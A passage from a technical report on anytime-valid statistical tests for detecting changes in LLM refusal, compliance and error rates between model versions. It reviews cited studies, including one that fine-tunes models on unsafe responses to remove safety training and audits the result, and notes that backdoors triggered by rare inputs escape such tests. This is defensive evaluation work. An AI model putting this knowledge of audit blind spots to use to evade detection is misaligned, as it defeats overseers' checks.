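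The choice of population also limits how long a sequential test can run. An anytime-valid test lets the evaluator continue whenever the result is inconclusive, but after 1,000 prompts the list is used up. Further passes collect new responses to the same prompts. For estimating one version's refusal rate with ρ = 0.8, any number of these passes adds at most as much information as 250 new prompts, so an evaluator who wants much more evidence has to write or collect new prompts.

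## Sequential tests for prompts given to both versions

Two versions of a model usually respond alike to a shared prompt, and matching responses don't show which version refuses more often. Tests for paired responses therefore use only the discordant pairs, where the two versions respond differently.

### Refusal against everything else

Suppose the evaluator treats compliance and errors as one category. Each prompt then has one of four outcomes: both versions refuse, neither refuses, only A refuses, or only B refuses. Prompts that both versions refuse add equally to the two refusal rates, so the rates are equal exactly when "only A" and "only B" are equally likely. Under marginal equality, if the evaluator draws prompts at random from a pool, each prompt that just one version refuses is therefore like the toss of a fair coin, however often the versions refuse and however strongly their responses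 are related. Under per-prompt equality the coin is fair on every prompt, so the prompts can come in any order.

Quinn McNemar built a test on this fact in 1947. Let b be the number of prompts that only A refuses and c the number that only B refuses. The test checks whether c is a plausible number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. It doesn't use the prompts on which the versions agree, as Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. In the table of 1,000 prompts, b is 15 + 5 = 20 and c is 45 + 5 = 50, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0004 for a single planned look.

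To make the test sequential, the evaluator applies the one-version e-process to the coin. A bettor who always puts a share θ of the money on "only B" has multiplied it by θ^c × (1 − θ)^b / (1/2)^(b+c) after b + c tosses. Averaging over all θ between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior replaces θ^c × (1 − θ)^b with its integral, b! c!/(b + c + 1)!. The e-value is

E = 2^(b+c) × b! × c! / (b + c + 1)!.

For b = 20 and c = 50, the paired e-value is about 103, above the threshold of 20. The two-sample e-value reached only about 3 on the same table, even with fixed bets chosen in hindsight to maximize it. If the counts had grown in constant proportion, the paired test would have rejected after about 730 prompts.

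Kotawala uses nearly the same e-process to compare models on benchmarks, but counts correct answers instead of refusals and averages over 98 evenly weighted values of θ. In the published counts for the HellaSwag benchmark, Gemma-7B alone answered 295 questions correctly and Llama-3-8B alone answered 249. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, which is significant at the 5% level, but the formula above gives an e-value of 0.38, which is below 1 and so provides no evidence of a difference.

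In another comparison, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the counts were 1,680 and 1,454. The formula gives an e-value of about 77, and Kotawala's 98-value version gives nearly the same, so these data cross the anytime-valid threshold, although Kotawala writes that they do not. The comparison narrowly misses Kotawala's separate criterion for sample size, which requires enough questions to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time. That is about 12,400 questions, and the benchmark has 12,032.

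The number of prompts a paired test needs depends on how often the versions disagree as well as on the difference in their rates. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) makes this point about clinical trials, noting that power depends on the share of discordant pairs that favour one side. In the table, exactly one version refuses on 7% of prompts, and B refuses in 71% of those cases. A bettor who knew these rates would typically need about 450 prompts to reach 20. If the same 3-point difference came with disagreement on 30% of prompts, B's share would be 55%, and the bettor would need about 2,000. The evaluator rarely knows the rate of disagreement in advance, which is a good reason to test sequentially.

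### Naming the version that refuses more

The uniform prior gives equal weight to both directions. An evaluator who wants to name the version with more refusals can run two one-sided e-processes, one measuring evidence that A refuses more and the other measuring evidence that B does. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does this with human judgments of which of two models gave the better answer, and stops when either process reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 20, the chance of naming the worse model is at most 5%, because only one of the two processes can lead to that mistake.

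If the models are equal, though, both processes can produce a false positive. Ziyao Wang's *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models read stock charts, uses a similar pair of processes and gives the combined test's error rate as 2α, or 10% here. An evaluator can also keep false findings of a difference below 5% by raising the threshold to 40.

The ranking method also selects prompts during the test, favouring those that seem likely to reveal a difference between the models. Its guarantee holds even if these predictions are poor, provided every prompt in the pool always has some chance of being selected.

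### One bet on three categories

A test of refusals alone can't detect a shift from compliance to errors. One remedy is to run McNemar's e-process separately for each category and average the e-values. In the table, the e-values are 103 for refusals, 41 for compliance and 0.22 for errors, and their average is 48.

The evaluator can also place a single bet on all three categories. Before each prompt, the evaluator gives every category a stake, λ_R, λ_C and λ_E, so that the largest stake exceeds the smallest by at most 1. If A's response falls in category Y_A and B's in category Y_B, the evaluator multiplies the running total by

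1 + λ(Y_B) − λ(Y_A).

The limit on the stakes keeps this multiplier from going below zero. With stakes of 0.4 on refusal, 0 on compliance and 0.1 on errors, the possible multipliers are:

| | B refuses | B complies | B makes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A complies | 1.4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| A makes an error | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

The multiplier is exactly 1 whenever both responses fall in the same category, so matching responses leave the e-value unchanged, whereas they usually lower the two-sample e-value slightly.

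Under marginal equality, Y_A and Y_B have the same distribution, so λ(Y_A) and λ(Y_B) have the same expected value and the expected multiplier is 1. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, whether or not the two quantities are independent, so the bet stays fair even if the versions refuse exactly the same prompts or never refuse the same one.

Adding the same amount to all three stakes doesn't change the bet, so the evaluator can fix the compliance stake at 0 and choose the other two. If the error stake is also 0, the bet is the same as a bet on McNemar's coin.

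*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) uses bets of this form for two streams of almost any kind of data, replacing the three stakes with a function of the observation. For category labels, no other type of bet on a single prompt can do better. Linear programming duality implies that for any payoff table with an expected value of at most 1 under every case of marginal equality, some choice of stakes gives multipliers at least as large in all nine cells.

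### Learning the stakes from earlier prompts

An evaluator who happened to choose the stakes 0.4, 0 and 0.1 in advance would have finished the 1,000 prompts with about 1,000 units. The best fixed stakes in hindsight, about 0.46 on refusals and 0.16 on errors, would have produced about 1,160 units. Nobody knows the best stakes beforehand, so the evaluator has to learn them using only the responses to earlier prompts.

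One way is to spread the money evenly over all permitted stakes, as with the crowd of bettors in the one-version test. For the data in the table, this gives about 45 units. That is less than the 103 from the refusal test, because the evaluator has to learn two stakes instead of one and the change is mostly in refusals. An evaluator who expects a change in refusals but wants some protection against missing other changes can divide the starting money between the two tests.

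*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) compares several other methods. The simplest, GRAPA, uses the fixed stake that would have made the most money so far. In the refusal test that stake is (c − b)/(c + b), which is dangerous early on. If only B refuses in the first discordant pair, the stake jumps to 1, and if only A refuses in the next, the evaluator loses all their money and cannot recover. The uniform prior in effect uses (c − b)/(c + b + 2), which is only 1/3 after the same first pair. Xu and colleagues also reduce early bets, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimated growth rate is.

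The online Newton step instead adjusts the stakes slightly after each observation. Even if an adversary chooses the data, its logarithmic winnings fall behind those of the best fixed stake by an amount that grows only like the logarithm of the sample size. Xu and colleagues argue that this protection against adversarial data is unnecessary when the observations are independent draws from a stable source. They also criticize GRAPA for relying on past winnings, which gives poor early bets as much weight as the latest ones. Their method leaves out each earlier observation in turn, refits the betting function to the rest, and checks how it would have done on the omitted one. With three categories, the function consists of only two numbers, so this method brings little improvement, but it can matter when a flexible model chooses the bets.

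All these methods keep the error guarantee because the bet is fair at any stake. But if the test assumes only marginal equality, the prompts must also arrive in random order. If B refuses more medical prompts and fewer security prompts, and all the medical prompts come first, the evaluator can make money on those prompts even though the overall rates are equal.

### Confidence sequences for the differences

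To test whether B's rates differ from A's by particular amounts δ_R, δ_C and δ_E, which must add up to zero, the evaluator subtracts the average gain that these differences would produce:

1 + λ(Y_B) − λ(Y_A) − (λ_R δ_R + λ_C δ_C + λ_E δ_E).

If the proposed differences are correct, the expected multiplier is again 1. The subtraction can make the multiplier negative, so the stakes need a tighter limit. A spread of at most 1/2 between the largest and smallest stake always prevents this, and the spread can be nearly 1 when the proposed differences are small. As in the earlier confidence sequences, the evaluator keeps every set of differences whose total is below 20, which also gives simultaneous intervals for the change in each category.

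Prompts on which the two versions agree now count as evidence. If the hypothesis is that B refuses 10 percentage points more often than A, one prompt on which both versions comply is slight evidence against it, and a thousand such prompts are strong evidence.

For refusals alone, averaging over all permitted stakes gives an interval of 0.4 to 5.8 points on the 1,000-prompt table. The ordinary paired interval, which is valid only if the data are analyzed once, is 1.4 to 4.6 points.

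A small change gives a confidence sequence for the ratio of the refusal rates. To test whether B refuses φ times as often as A, the evaluator scores each prompt 1 if B refuses and 0 otherwise, then subtracts φ if A refuses. The evaluator then multiplies the total by 1 + λ × score. If φ is the true ratio, the average score is zero. The multiplier can't become negative if λ is between −1 and 1/φ.

### A neural network that chooses the stakes

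The auditing test of Richter and colleagues uses the same bet, but a neural network sets the stakes. It works with any function that scores a response between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity classifier. The auditor sends each new prompt to both the original model and the current one and scores the two responses. A small network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a stake between −1/2 and 1/2, and the auditor multiplies the total by 1 plus the original model's stake minus the current model's. The auditor then retrains the network on all the scores so far to find the stakes that would have made the most money. The original model's stake comes first here, but the order doesn't matter because the network can learn either sign.

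When the only outcomes are refusals, compliance and errors, the network has three possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a table of three stakes. Its flexibility helps with continuous scores, where two models can have the same average toxicity but different proportions of extremely toxic responses. It can also take several scores at once to test several behaviours together. Richter and colleagues write their proof for independent pairs of scores, but it also covers shared prompts.

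Almost any update changes a model's behaviour slightly, and an auditor may not want an alarm for every trivial change, so the test has a tolerance, ε. Its null hypothesis is that no permitted network could gain more than ε per prompt on average. For three categories, this maximum gain is approximately the total probability that has moved between categories. If B refuses 3 percentage points more often than A, complies 3 points less often and makes errors equally often, the gain is about 0.03. Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by e^ε. Its expected value is then at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the false positive guarantee holds.

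However, the division makes changes harder to detect, because it reduces the total by a factor of e^ε at every prompt, even when the responses agree. With a tolerance of 1 point, 1,000 prompts reduce it by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. In the table, the rates differ by 3 points, three times the tolerance. If the table's proportions are correct, then even with the best possible stakes, the total grows by only about 0.7% per prompt before the division and shrinks by about 0.3% per prompt after it. The test would almost certainly fail to detect the change, however long it ran.

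This contradicts a step in the consistency proof, where Richter and colleagues state that some network can increase its wealth in the long run whenever the true distance exceeds ε. That is correct for ε = 0 but not for larger tolerances, because a change can exceed the tolerance and still produce growth smaller than the fixed deduction of ε.

Making the charge proportional to the stakes solves the problem. If w is the difference between the largest and smallest stake, the evaluator can use

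1 + λ(Y_B) − λ(Y_A) − εw,

with w at most 1/(1 + ε). If no more than ε of the probability has moved, the bets gain at most εw on average, so the expected multiplier is still at most 1. But a cautious bettor now pays a small charge, and some stakes make money in the long run whenever the change exceeds the tolerance. With a 1-point tolerance and the table's proportions, the total can grow by about 0.3% per prompt.

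### Equal totals and a symmetric table

Two versions can have the same category totals even when many prompts have changed category. Suppose an update affects only 90 prompts: 30 move from refusal to compliance, 30 from compliance to errors, and 30 from errors to refusal. Every category loses 30 prompts and gains 30, so the totals stay the same. Yet the changes clearly have a pattern. For example, 30 prompts moved from refusal to compliance, but none moved the other way.

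The Stuart-Maxwell test, from a 1955 paper by Stuart, compares only the two versions' category totals. *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) proposes it for two algorithms that sort the same texts into three classes. A significant result means that the two versions' shares differ for at least one class. Bowker's test, from 1948, checks whether the paired table is symmetric. *A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance* (2024) states this hypothesis in terms of coins. If a prompt falls in one of two mirror-image cells, such as "A refuses, B complies" and "A complies, B refuses", each cell has probability 1/2. Three categories give three such coins. Two categories give only one, and both tests then reduce to McNemar's.

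The three-category bet tests marginal equality, so with fixed stakes it can't profit from the cycle. The cycle's three multipliers are non-negative and always add up to 3, so their product is at most 1. To test symmetry sequentially, the evaluator computes McNemar's e-value for each of the three pairs of categories and multiplies the results. Multiplying is valid because each prompt affects at most one of the three e-values, and under symmetry a change between two categories is equally likely in either direction, whatever happened on earlier prompts.

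| | The 1,000-prompt table | The cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart-Maxwell statistic (p-value) | 13.5 (0.001) | 0 (1) |
| Bowker statistic (p-value) | 15 (0.002) | 90 (below 10⁻¹⁸) |
| E-value against marginal equality, averaged over stakes | about 45 | below 1 |
| E-value against symmetry | 35 | 4 × 10²² |

A developer who wants to know whether users will meet more refusals should test marginal equality, because rejecting symmetry alone doesn't answer that question. A developer who moves a model to new hardware and expects no change at all should test symmetry. If both versions have the same probability of giving each category of response to a given prompt, and they sample their responses independently, then "A in i, B in j" is as likely as the reverse, so symmetry holds.

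A symmetric table still doesn't guarantee that the two versions behave the same way on each prompt. In the earlier example, A refuses 30% of medical prompts and 10% of security prompts, and B does the reverse. Each version is the only one to refuse on 17% of prompts, so the table is symmetric, and only a test that separates the topics can detect the difference.

The distinction also matters for permutation tests, which randomly swap the labels "A" and "B" within each prompt and check how unusual the real arrangement is. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (Bugni, Bunting and Ren, 2024) studies such tests for independent units, each measured several times, with any dependence within a unit. The tests are exact in finite samples if swapping the labels leaves the joint distribution unchanged, which for two versions means symmetry. Under marginal equality alone, they are only approximately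 valid in large samples, whereas the betting test is valid at any sample size. With three or more versions, even the large-sample guarantee for permutation tests fails unless the test statistic accounts for the estimated variances and covariances.

### Several responses to each prompt

If each version gives several responses to a prompt, the evaluator should again place one bet per prompt, as in the one-version test, and average the stakes:

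1 + (average of λ over B's responses) − (average of λ over A's responses).

Suppose A complies five times, and B refuses three times and complies twice. With a stake of 0.4 on refusal and 0 on compliance, the averaged bet has a multiplier of 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.24. Treating the responses as five separate pairs would give 1.4³ ≈ 2.74. The averaged bet is fair under marginal equality, even if A and B give different numbers of responses, because each average has the same expected value as a single response's stake.

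Separate bets on the five pairs are not fair. If A refuses one half of the prompts and B refuses the other half, five separate bets multiply the total by either 1.4⁵ = 5.38 or 0.6⁵ = 0.08, for an average of 2.73 per prompt. The averaged bet multiplies it by either 1.4 or 0.6, for an average of 1, as a fair bet requires.

Shuffling the pairs doesn't help, because with fixed stakes the final total is a product, which is the same in any order. Ziyao Wang gives the same warning about pairs of stock charts from the same asset and period, and recommends betting on the average score of each such group.

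The evaluator should decide how many responses to collect before seeing any of them. Someone who samples B until it refuses and then takes the average will overestimate B's refusal rate.

Collecting several responses to each prompt from each version reduces the number of prompts needed but usually increases the total number of responses. In the 1,000-prompt table, the difference between the versions' refusal scores has a variance of 0.069 per prompt. Suppose 0.010 of this comes from real variation in the difference across prompts and 0.059 from randomness in the responses. Averaging five responses per version would then cut the variance to 0.010 + 0.059/5 = 0.022. A bettor who knew the rates would need roughly 160 prompts instead of 450, but 800 responses from each version instead of 450. Repetition is worthwhile mainly when good prompts are harder to get than responses.

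### Running the same prompts again

Running the list again after an inconclusive result and continuing to bet can inflate the e-value without teaching the evaluator anything new about the wider population of prompts. If the model's responses are completely repeatable, a second pass through the 1,000 prompts produces an identical table. The counts double to 40 and 100, and McNemar's e-value rises from 103 to about 56,000.

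The bets in the second pass are unfair because the prompts are no longer fresh draws. By chance, any list contains slightly too many prompts on which one of the versions refuses more. The test allows for this sampling error in the first pass, but in the second pass the same imbalance recurs after the evaluator has already adjusted the stakes to it. Unless the two versions have exactly equal average rates on this particular list, enough passes will push the total past any threshold, even if marginal equality holds in the population.

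Averaging the new responses with the old ones doesn't solve this, because the evaluator has already settled the bet on each prompt and knows the result. But the evaluator can still use the second pass to choose stakes for new prompts, since those stakes can depend on any information about old ones.

Further passes through the list are still valid for testing per-prompt equality, as with the two-sample e-value. They can show that the versions behave differently on the list, but not that their overall rates differ in the population.

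A similar problem arises if A's responses are already stored and the evaluator runs only B. Suppose both versions refuse 30% of prompts in the population, but A refused only 28% of the prompts on this list. An evaluator who looks up that figure can bet on extra refusals from B and expect to win, although the versions are equal. The stakes for a prompt must therefore not depend on A's stored responses to that prompt or to later ones. The evaluator also can't use those responses to select the prompts. If B receives only the prompts that A refused, it can't refuse more of them than A did and will probably refuse fewer.

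## Tests run on simulated data and on language models

An anytime-valid test is proven to give at most 5% false positives if its assumptions hold, but the proof doesn't show how many prompts a real comparison will take. Several research groups have measured this on simulated data and on language models. Their experiments use yes-or-no outcomes, such as right and wrong answers, or continuous scores, such as toxicity ratings. None compared two models on three response categories, so the numbers are only a rough guide for comparing refusals, compliance and errors.

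### False positives

Turner and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons of two groups that both had a true rate of 10%. They tested after every pair of observations, up to 1,000 pairs, using both their two-sample e-value and Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. The e-value's false positive rate stayed below 5%, while the rate for Fisher's test rose quickly. They show the rates only as curves. Pocock gives a false positive rate of 53% for testing normally distributed data 1,000 times as they accumulate. The rate for Fisher's test should be somewhat lower because it is conservative when counts are small.

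Kotawala checked the paired e-process similarly, using simulated right and wrong answers modeled on two pairs of real language models. When there was no true difference, the test gave false positives in 3.5% of 600 runs for one pair and 4.3% for the other.

Richter and colleagues tested for false positives on real models by comparing a model with itself. They gave each prompt to the same model twice, with different random seeds, and ran their betting test on up to 4,000 prompts. They did this 24 times for each of three models, and the false positive rates stayed below 5%, but 24 runs are too few to measure a rate this low. One false positive in 24 runs is a rate of 4.2%, and a model with none could still have a true rate of nearly 12%.

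The same problem affects Richter and colleagues' comparison with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of scores have the same distribution. They repeated it after every 25 prompts and got false positives in 2 of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third. Their own test produced one false positive in all 72 runs. They conclude that repeated looks inflated the standard test's error rate. Repeated looks should do this in theory, but these counts are weak evidence that they did, since a test with a true false positive rate of 5% gives two or more false positives in 24 runs about a third of the time. If anything, 160 looks should have produced more false positives, and the shared prompts may explain why they didn't. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes independent samples, but two responses to the same prompt tend to have similar toxicity, which makes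 the samples more alike than independent ones would be.

An evaluator can check a new testing program the same way, using one stored set of paired responses. In each run, the program swaps the labels "A" and "B" at random within every prompt, which makes the null hypothesis of symmetry true by construction. The evaluator should use about 500 runs, which is enough to estimate a 5% false-positive rate to within 2 percentage points.

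### How much pairing saves

Kotawala's main data come from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their benchmark scores. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered four benchmarks, giving ten pairs per benchmark and 40 comparisons in all. For each comparison, Kotawala calculated how many questions a paired test with a single planned analysis would need to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time.

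Miller's formula for separate samples requires more questions than pairing in every case. Pairing reduced the number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. These factors were close to 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same question. Pairing should usually save more when comparing a model with its modified successor, because they tend to agree more than unrelated models do. In the earlier table of 1,000 prompts, r is 0.83 and pairing cuts the required sample by a factor of about 6.

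To check the calculation, Kotawala took three pairs with gaps between 6 and 10 points and repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size from the real answers. The paired test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the draws, close to the intended 80%.

Kotawala calls a comparison "unresolved" if the benchmark has fewer questions than the calculation requires. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven with a gap of 2 points or less, and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. The label adds no information to an ordinary p-value, because the calculation uses the observed gap and "unresolved" therefore just means that the p-value is above about 0.005. A comparison can be significant at the 5% level and still be unresolved.

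Kotawala also compared neighbors among the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The number of unresolved comparisons depends on what the test has to guarantee:

| Type of test | Leaderboard v1 (40 pairs) | MMLU-Pro (9 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 11 | 4 |
| One planned look, corrected for the number of pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Anytime-valid | 14 | 5 |
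| One planned look, corrected for clustering by subject | not calculated | 6 |

### The price of anytime validity

The anytime-valid row is based on an assumed 2.15-fold increase in the required number of questions at the size of MMLU-Pro. By coincidence, pairing reduces the required number by the same factor at the median, so for a typical leaderboard comparison, an anytime-valid paired test needs about as many questions as a single planned test that doesn't use the pairing.

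The extra unresolved MMLU-Pro pair is the one in fifth and sixth place, the earlier example that passes the threshold of 20 but narrowly misses the sample-size criterion. On the published counts, McNemar's exact test, used once on all the questions, rejects equality at the 5% level for six of the nine pairs, and the e-process with a uniform prior rejects it for five. The tests disagree on the pair in eighth and ninth place, where one model alone was right on 787 questions and the other alone on 684. The p-value for this pair is 0.008, but the e-value is only about 1.2.

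In simulations based on two real pairs, the e-process needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as the planned test. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the e-process detected the difference in 97% to 100% of runs, while the planned sample size was chosen for 80% power. A planned test needs 1.9 times as many questions to raise its power from 80% to 97%, and 2.3 times as many to raise it to 99%. An evaluator who wants to be almost certain of detecting a difference therefore needs few or no extra questions on average to get anytime validity.

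Turner and colleagues compared their e-value with Fisher's exact test on separate samples. For each true difference, they found the maximum sample size that gave the e-value 80% power and the average number of observations when the test could stop early. This average was very similar to the fixed sample size for Fisher's test, and considerably smaller when the bets assumed the correct difference between the groups. But when the bets assumed a difference of 4 points and the true difference was much larger, the test needed more observations than it did with no assumption.

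When Turner and colleagues compared four groups, the e-value needed fewer observations on average than a chi-squared test once the groups' rates spanned about 45 percentage points, for example 10%, 25%, 40% and 55%. They suggest this is because the chi-squared test is unreliable for small samples. But with two groups and differences of this size, the e-value needed more observations on average than Fisher's test.

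This matters for the usual defense of anytime-valid tests, which is that they can stop early when the difference is large. They do stop early, but an evaluator who knew that the difference was large would have planned a small test in the first place. The advantage comes from not having to know. The following estimates are for the paired test of refusals, with a uniform prior:

| Only B refuses | Only A refuses | Prompts for a planned test with 80% power | Prompts until the e-value reaches 20 |
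|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3% | 65 | 80 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 | 730 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,900 | 5,600 |

The planned test needs fewer prompts in every row if the evaluator correctly guesses which row applies. The last column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the observed proportions match the true ones, so many runs will take longer. In the middle row, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a rejection must allow for 1,100 to 1,200 prompts with the sequential test, about twice the 600 of the planned test.

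Suppose the evaluator plans for the middle row but another row is true. If the first row is true, the planned test uses 600 prompts to detect a difference that the e-process would typically have detected after 80, and if version B is live, several hundred extra users may be refused needlessly. If the third row is true, the planned test has only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and the evaluator can't add prompts without losing the error guarantee.

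A group-sequential test is better than the e-process for an evaluator who knows the smallest difference that matters and is content with five planned looks at the data. With five equally spaced looks and Pocock's threshold, the maximum sample for the middle row is about 740 prompts, and early stopping reduces the average to about 480. The e-process is better when there is no natural maximum sample size, when a large change would need an immediate response, or when somebody may want to continue the evaluation later.

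Planned tests and e-processes are closely related. Brannath and Fischer prove that any multi-stage design of a common type, in which the analyst can change later stages after seeing earlier ones, is equivalent to a sequence of e-values. Even an ordinary test at the 5% level is a bet of this kind, with all the bettor's money staked on the p-value being at most 0.05. The bettor receives 20 times the stake if it is and loses everything otherwise. Planned tests use up the whole 5% error allowance because they are all-or-nothing bets, whereas the evidence from an unfinished e-process can still be used later.

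An evaluator can start with an e-process and finish with a planned test. Suppose the e-value is 5 and there is money for only 200 more prompts. Before seeing the responses, the evaluator can decide to stake the whole e-value on one ordinary test of those 200 prompts, at a level of 5/20 = 25%. If the test's p-value is at most 0.25, the e-value becomes 5 × 4 = 20 and the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis, with an overall error rate still at most 5%. Otherwise the e-value drops to zero and the earlier evidence is lost. This is a good choice when the budget is final.

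### Detecting altered models

Richter and colleagues examined whether a betting test detects when someone has removed a model's safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 50,000 instructions with unsafe responses and saved ten versions of each during training. They compared every altered version with its original on prompts designed to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, roughly the share of readers who would find it toxic.

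Richter and colleagues ran each comparison 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts per run and checking for a difference after every 100. For Llama 3, the test detected a difference in almost 80% of cases even for the versions most similar to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test took longer but eventually reached the same detection rates.

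Deliberate training on unsafe responses is a large change. A more realistic experiment used five versions of Llama 3 trained on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and turning code into text. All five became more toxic on average. With a small tolerance for change and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected the change in all five versions in all 24 runs. The most toxic version, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a separate Llama 3 model tuned to refuse less. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a toxicity score also measures refusals.

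Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each model's estimated distance from the original. For one model, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances above the estimated distance, where the rate should be at most 5%. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three alarms. The probability of three or more is 11.6%, so chance is a reasonable explanation. The alarms may also have been correct. The estimated distances for two heavily altered models kept growing as the network that measured them received more data, so the true distance may have been larger than the tolerance.

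The test made its fastest detection on translation, where Llama 3 8B scored 0.17 on a standard measure of quality and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.30. It detected this difference within 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. For two larger models, which scored 0.08 and 0.12, it detected no difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The tolerance for the larger models was 0.0604, about eight times the earlier one. Richter and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt may help larger models more, which would have led them to set a higher tolerance. Over 600 prompts, the test's fixed deduction for this tolerance shrinks the running total by a factor of e^36, so the negative result is only weak evidence that the larger models translate equally well.

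Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are changes that appear only in response to a rare trigger. If no prompt in the evaluation contains the trigger, no statistical test can detect the change.

### Questions from the same subject

Clustering by subject affected the MMLU-Pro results more than anytime validity did. The clearest case is the comparison between the fourth- and fifth-place models, which scored 70.0% and 63.4%. If the questions are independent, a planned test needs 432 of them to detect this gap with 80% power. After correcting for clustering, Kotawala estimates that the test needs 13,621 questions, which is more than the whole benchmark contains.

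The required sample rises so much because the gap between the two models differs greatly from subject to subject. The correlation between the score differences on two questions from the same subject is only 0.036, but each subject has about 859 questions, which gives a design effect of 31.5. The 12,032 questions are therefore equivalent to about 382 independent ones, fewer than the 432 required. The gap averages 6.6 points, and the correlation implies that it has a standard deviation of about 9 points between subjects, so the lower-ranked model probably does better in some of them. A benchmark with 14 other subjects might have shown a much smaller gap, or a larger one.

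However, this comparison is borderline. The observed gap is about 2.6 standard errors after the correction, which would still be significant at the 5% level in a single planned test. When Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects at random, the pair was unresolved in 55% of the samples. The result for fifth and sixth place is much more stable. The number of questions required for that pair rises from 5,787 to 39,009, and it was unresolved in 99.7% of the samples.

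The number of unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs also depends on how an evaluator groups the questions. Random groups brought the number back to four, as they should, and splitting each subject in half gave five. Grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty made all nine pairs unresolved, but this result deserves little weight. Kotawala defined difficulty by how well the same ten models had answered, and the correction treats the groups as a random sample from many possible groups, which is hard to imagine for levels of difficulty.

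The same objection applies to subjects if the evaluator cares only about these 14. The gap between fourth and fifth place is then about 15 standard errors. The correction is appropriate if the subjects represent others that users will ask about. The same issue arises when prompts for testing refusals cover, say, 14 kinds of harmful request.

An anytime-valid test gathers evidence slowly when the data fall into a few large clusters. To stay valid when questions within a subject are correlated, the evaluator could place one bet per subject on the average difference between the models. Even with the largest permitted stake and the average gap of 6.6 points in every subject, the total after 14 subjects would be only 1.066^14, or about 2.4. Reaching 20 would take around 50 subjects. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the topics in a prompt set should therefore use more topics and fewer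 prompts per topic.

### Choosing which prompts to run

Attempts to save money by running the more informative prompts first have had modest results so far. Hsu and Shekhar simulated one model answering questions from a fixed list of 500 and counted how many questions were needed to estimate the share of right answers to a chosen precision. They compared random selection with three rules that chose questions using predictions from earlier models' results. No rule was best across the five kinds of simulated data, and random selection was competitive in all of them for their betting method.

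If the evaluator rarely selects a question, its answer must count for more when it is selected, or the estimate would be biased towards the questions selected often. One rarely selected question can then change the total a great deal, so the evaluator has to keep every stake small to avoid going below zero. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, the loss from smaller stakes could outweigh the gain from better selection, even when the selection rule used the true probability of a right answer to every question.

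*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* reports a small gain on human judgments from three public datasets. When a language model predicted which prompts would be informative, the test needed fewer judgments than with random selection in 57% to 59% of trials. A rule that favored prompts with uncertain outcomes did worse than random selection on all three datasets.

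The test named the right winner in 92%, 86% and 97% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. A 5% error guarantee covers only winners named after the e-value reaches the threshold, so the two lower figures don't necessarily contradict it. In the dataset with 86%, every pair of models had fewer than 100 judgments. If people prefer the better model 60% of the time, even a test set to that exact rate would typically need about 150 judgments to reach the threshold.

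The savings were much larger when the goal was to rank many models. The method compared only the pairs that a sorting algorithm needed and stopped each comparison early, which let it rank 46 models with about 10% of the available judgments. The ranking agreed with 61.0% of human preferences, compared with 62.6% for a standard method that used all the data. For the other two datasets, with 17 and 19 models, the sorting method needed 7% and 22% of the judgments. An evaluator comparing only two versions would not get most of this saving, because there are no other pairs to skip.

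### What happens to errors

Studies that record only two outcomes have to decide how to handle errors, and the choice can affect the result. Kotawala also tested four commercially hosted models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The analysis excluded every question on which any of the four produced an error, which left 1,350. This removed more than half of the data, along with any information about which model fails most often. The remaining questions may also be unrepresentative, for instance if long calculations are more likely to time out.

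A continuous score can also hide errors. A toxicity classifier is likely to give low scores to both a polite refusal and an empty response, because neither contains toxic language. A test like that of Richter and colleagues could therefore miss an update that turned refusals into time-outs, whereas a test with three categories would count it as a change.

Earlier simulations by Lindon and Malek and by Ryu and Wornell used three-category data, but they concern the multinomial model itself, not language model responses. For a paired comparison, the closest available evidence is the earlier calculation on the 1,000-prompt table, where testing all three categories gave a lower e-value than testing refusals alone. An evaluator can measure this loss of sensitivity before a real comparison by taking stored responses from version A, changing a known share of the labels from compliance to refusal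 or error, and counting how many prompts the test needs to detect the change.

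## Measurements of how stable the categories are

The number of prompts a test needs depends on how consistently each version handles the same prompt and how reliably the judge labels the responses. Recent studies have measured the first by repeating prompts and the second by labeling the same responses twice.

### The same prompt, twenty times

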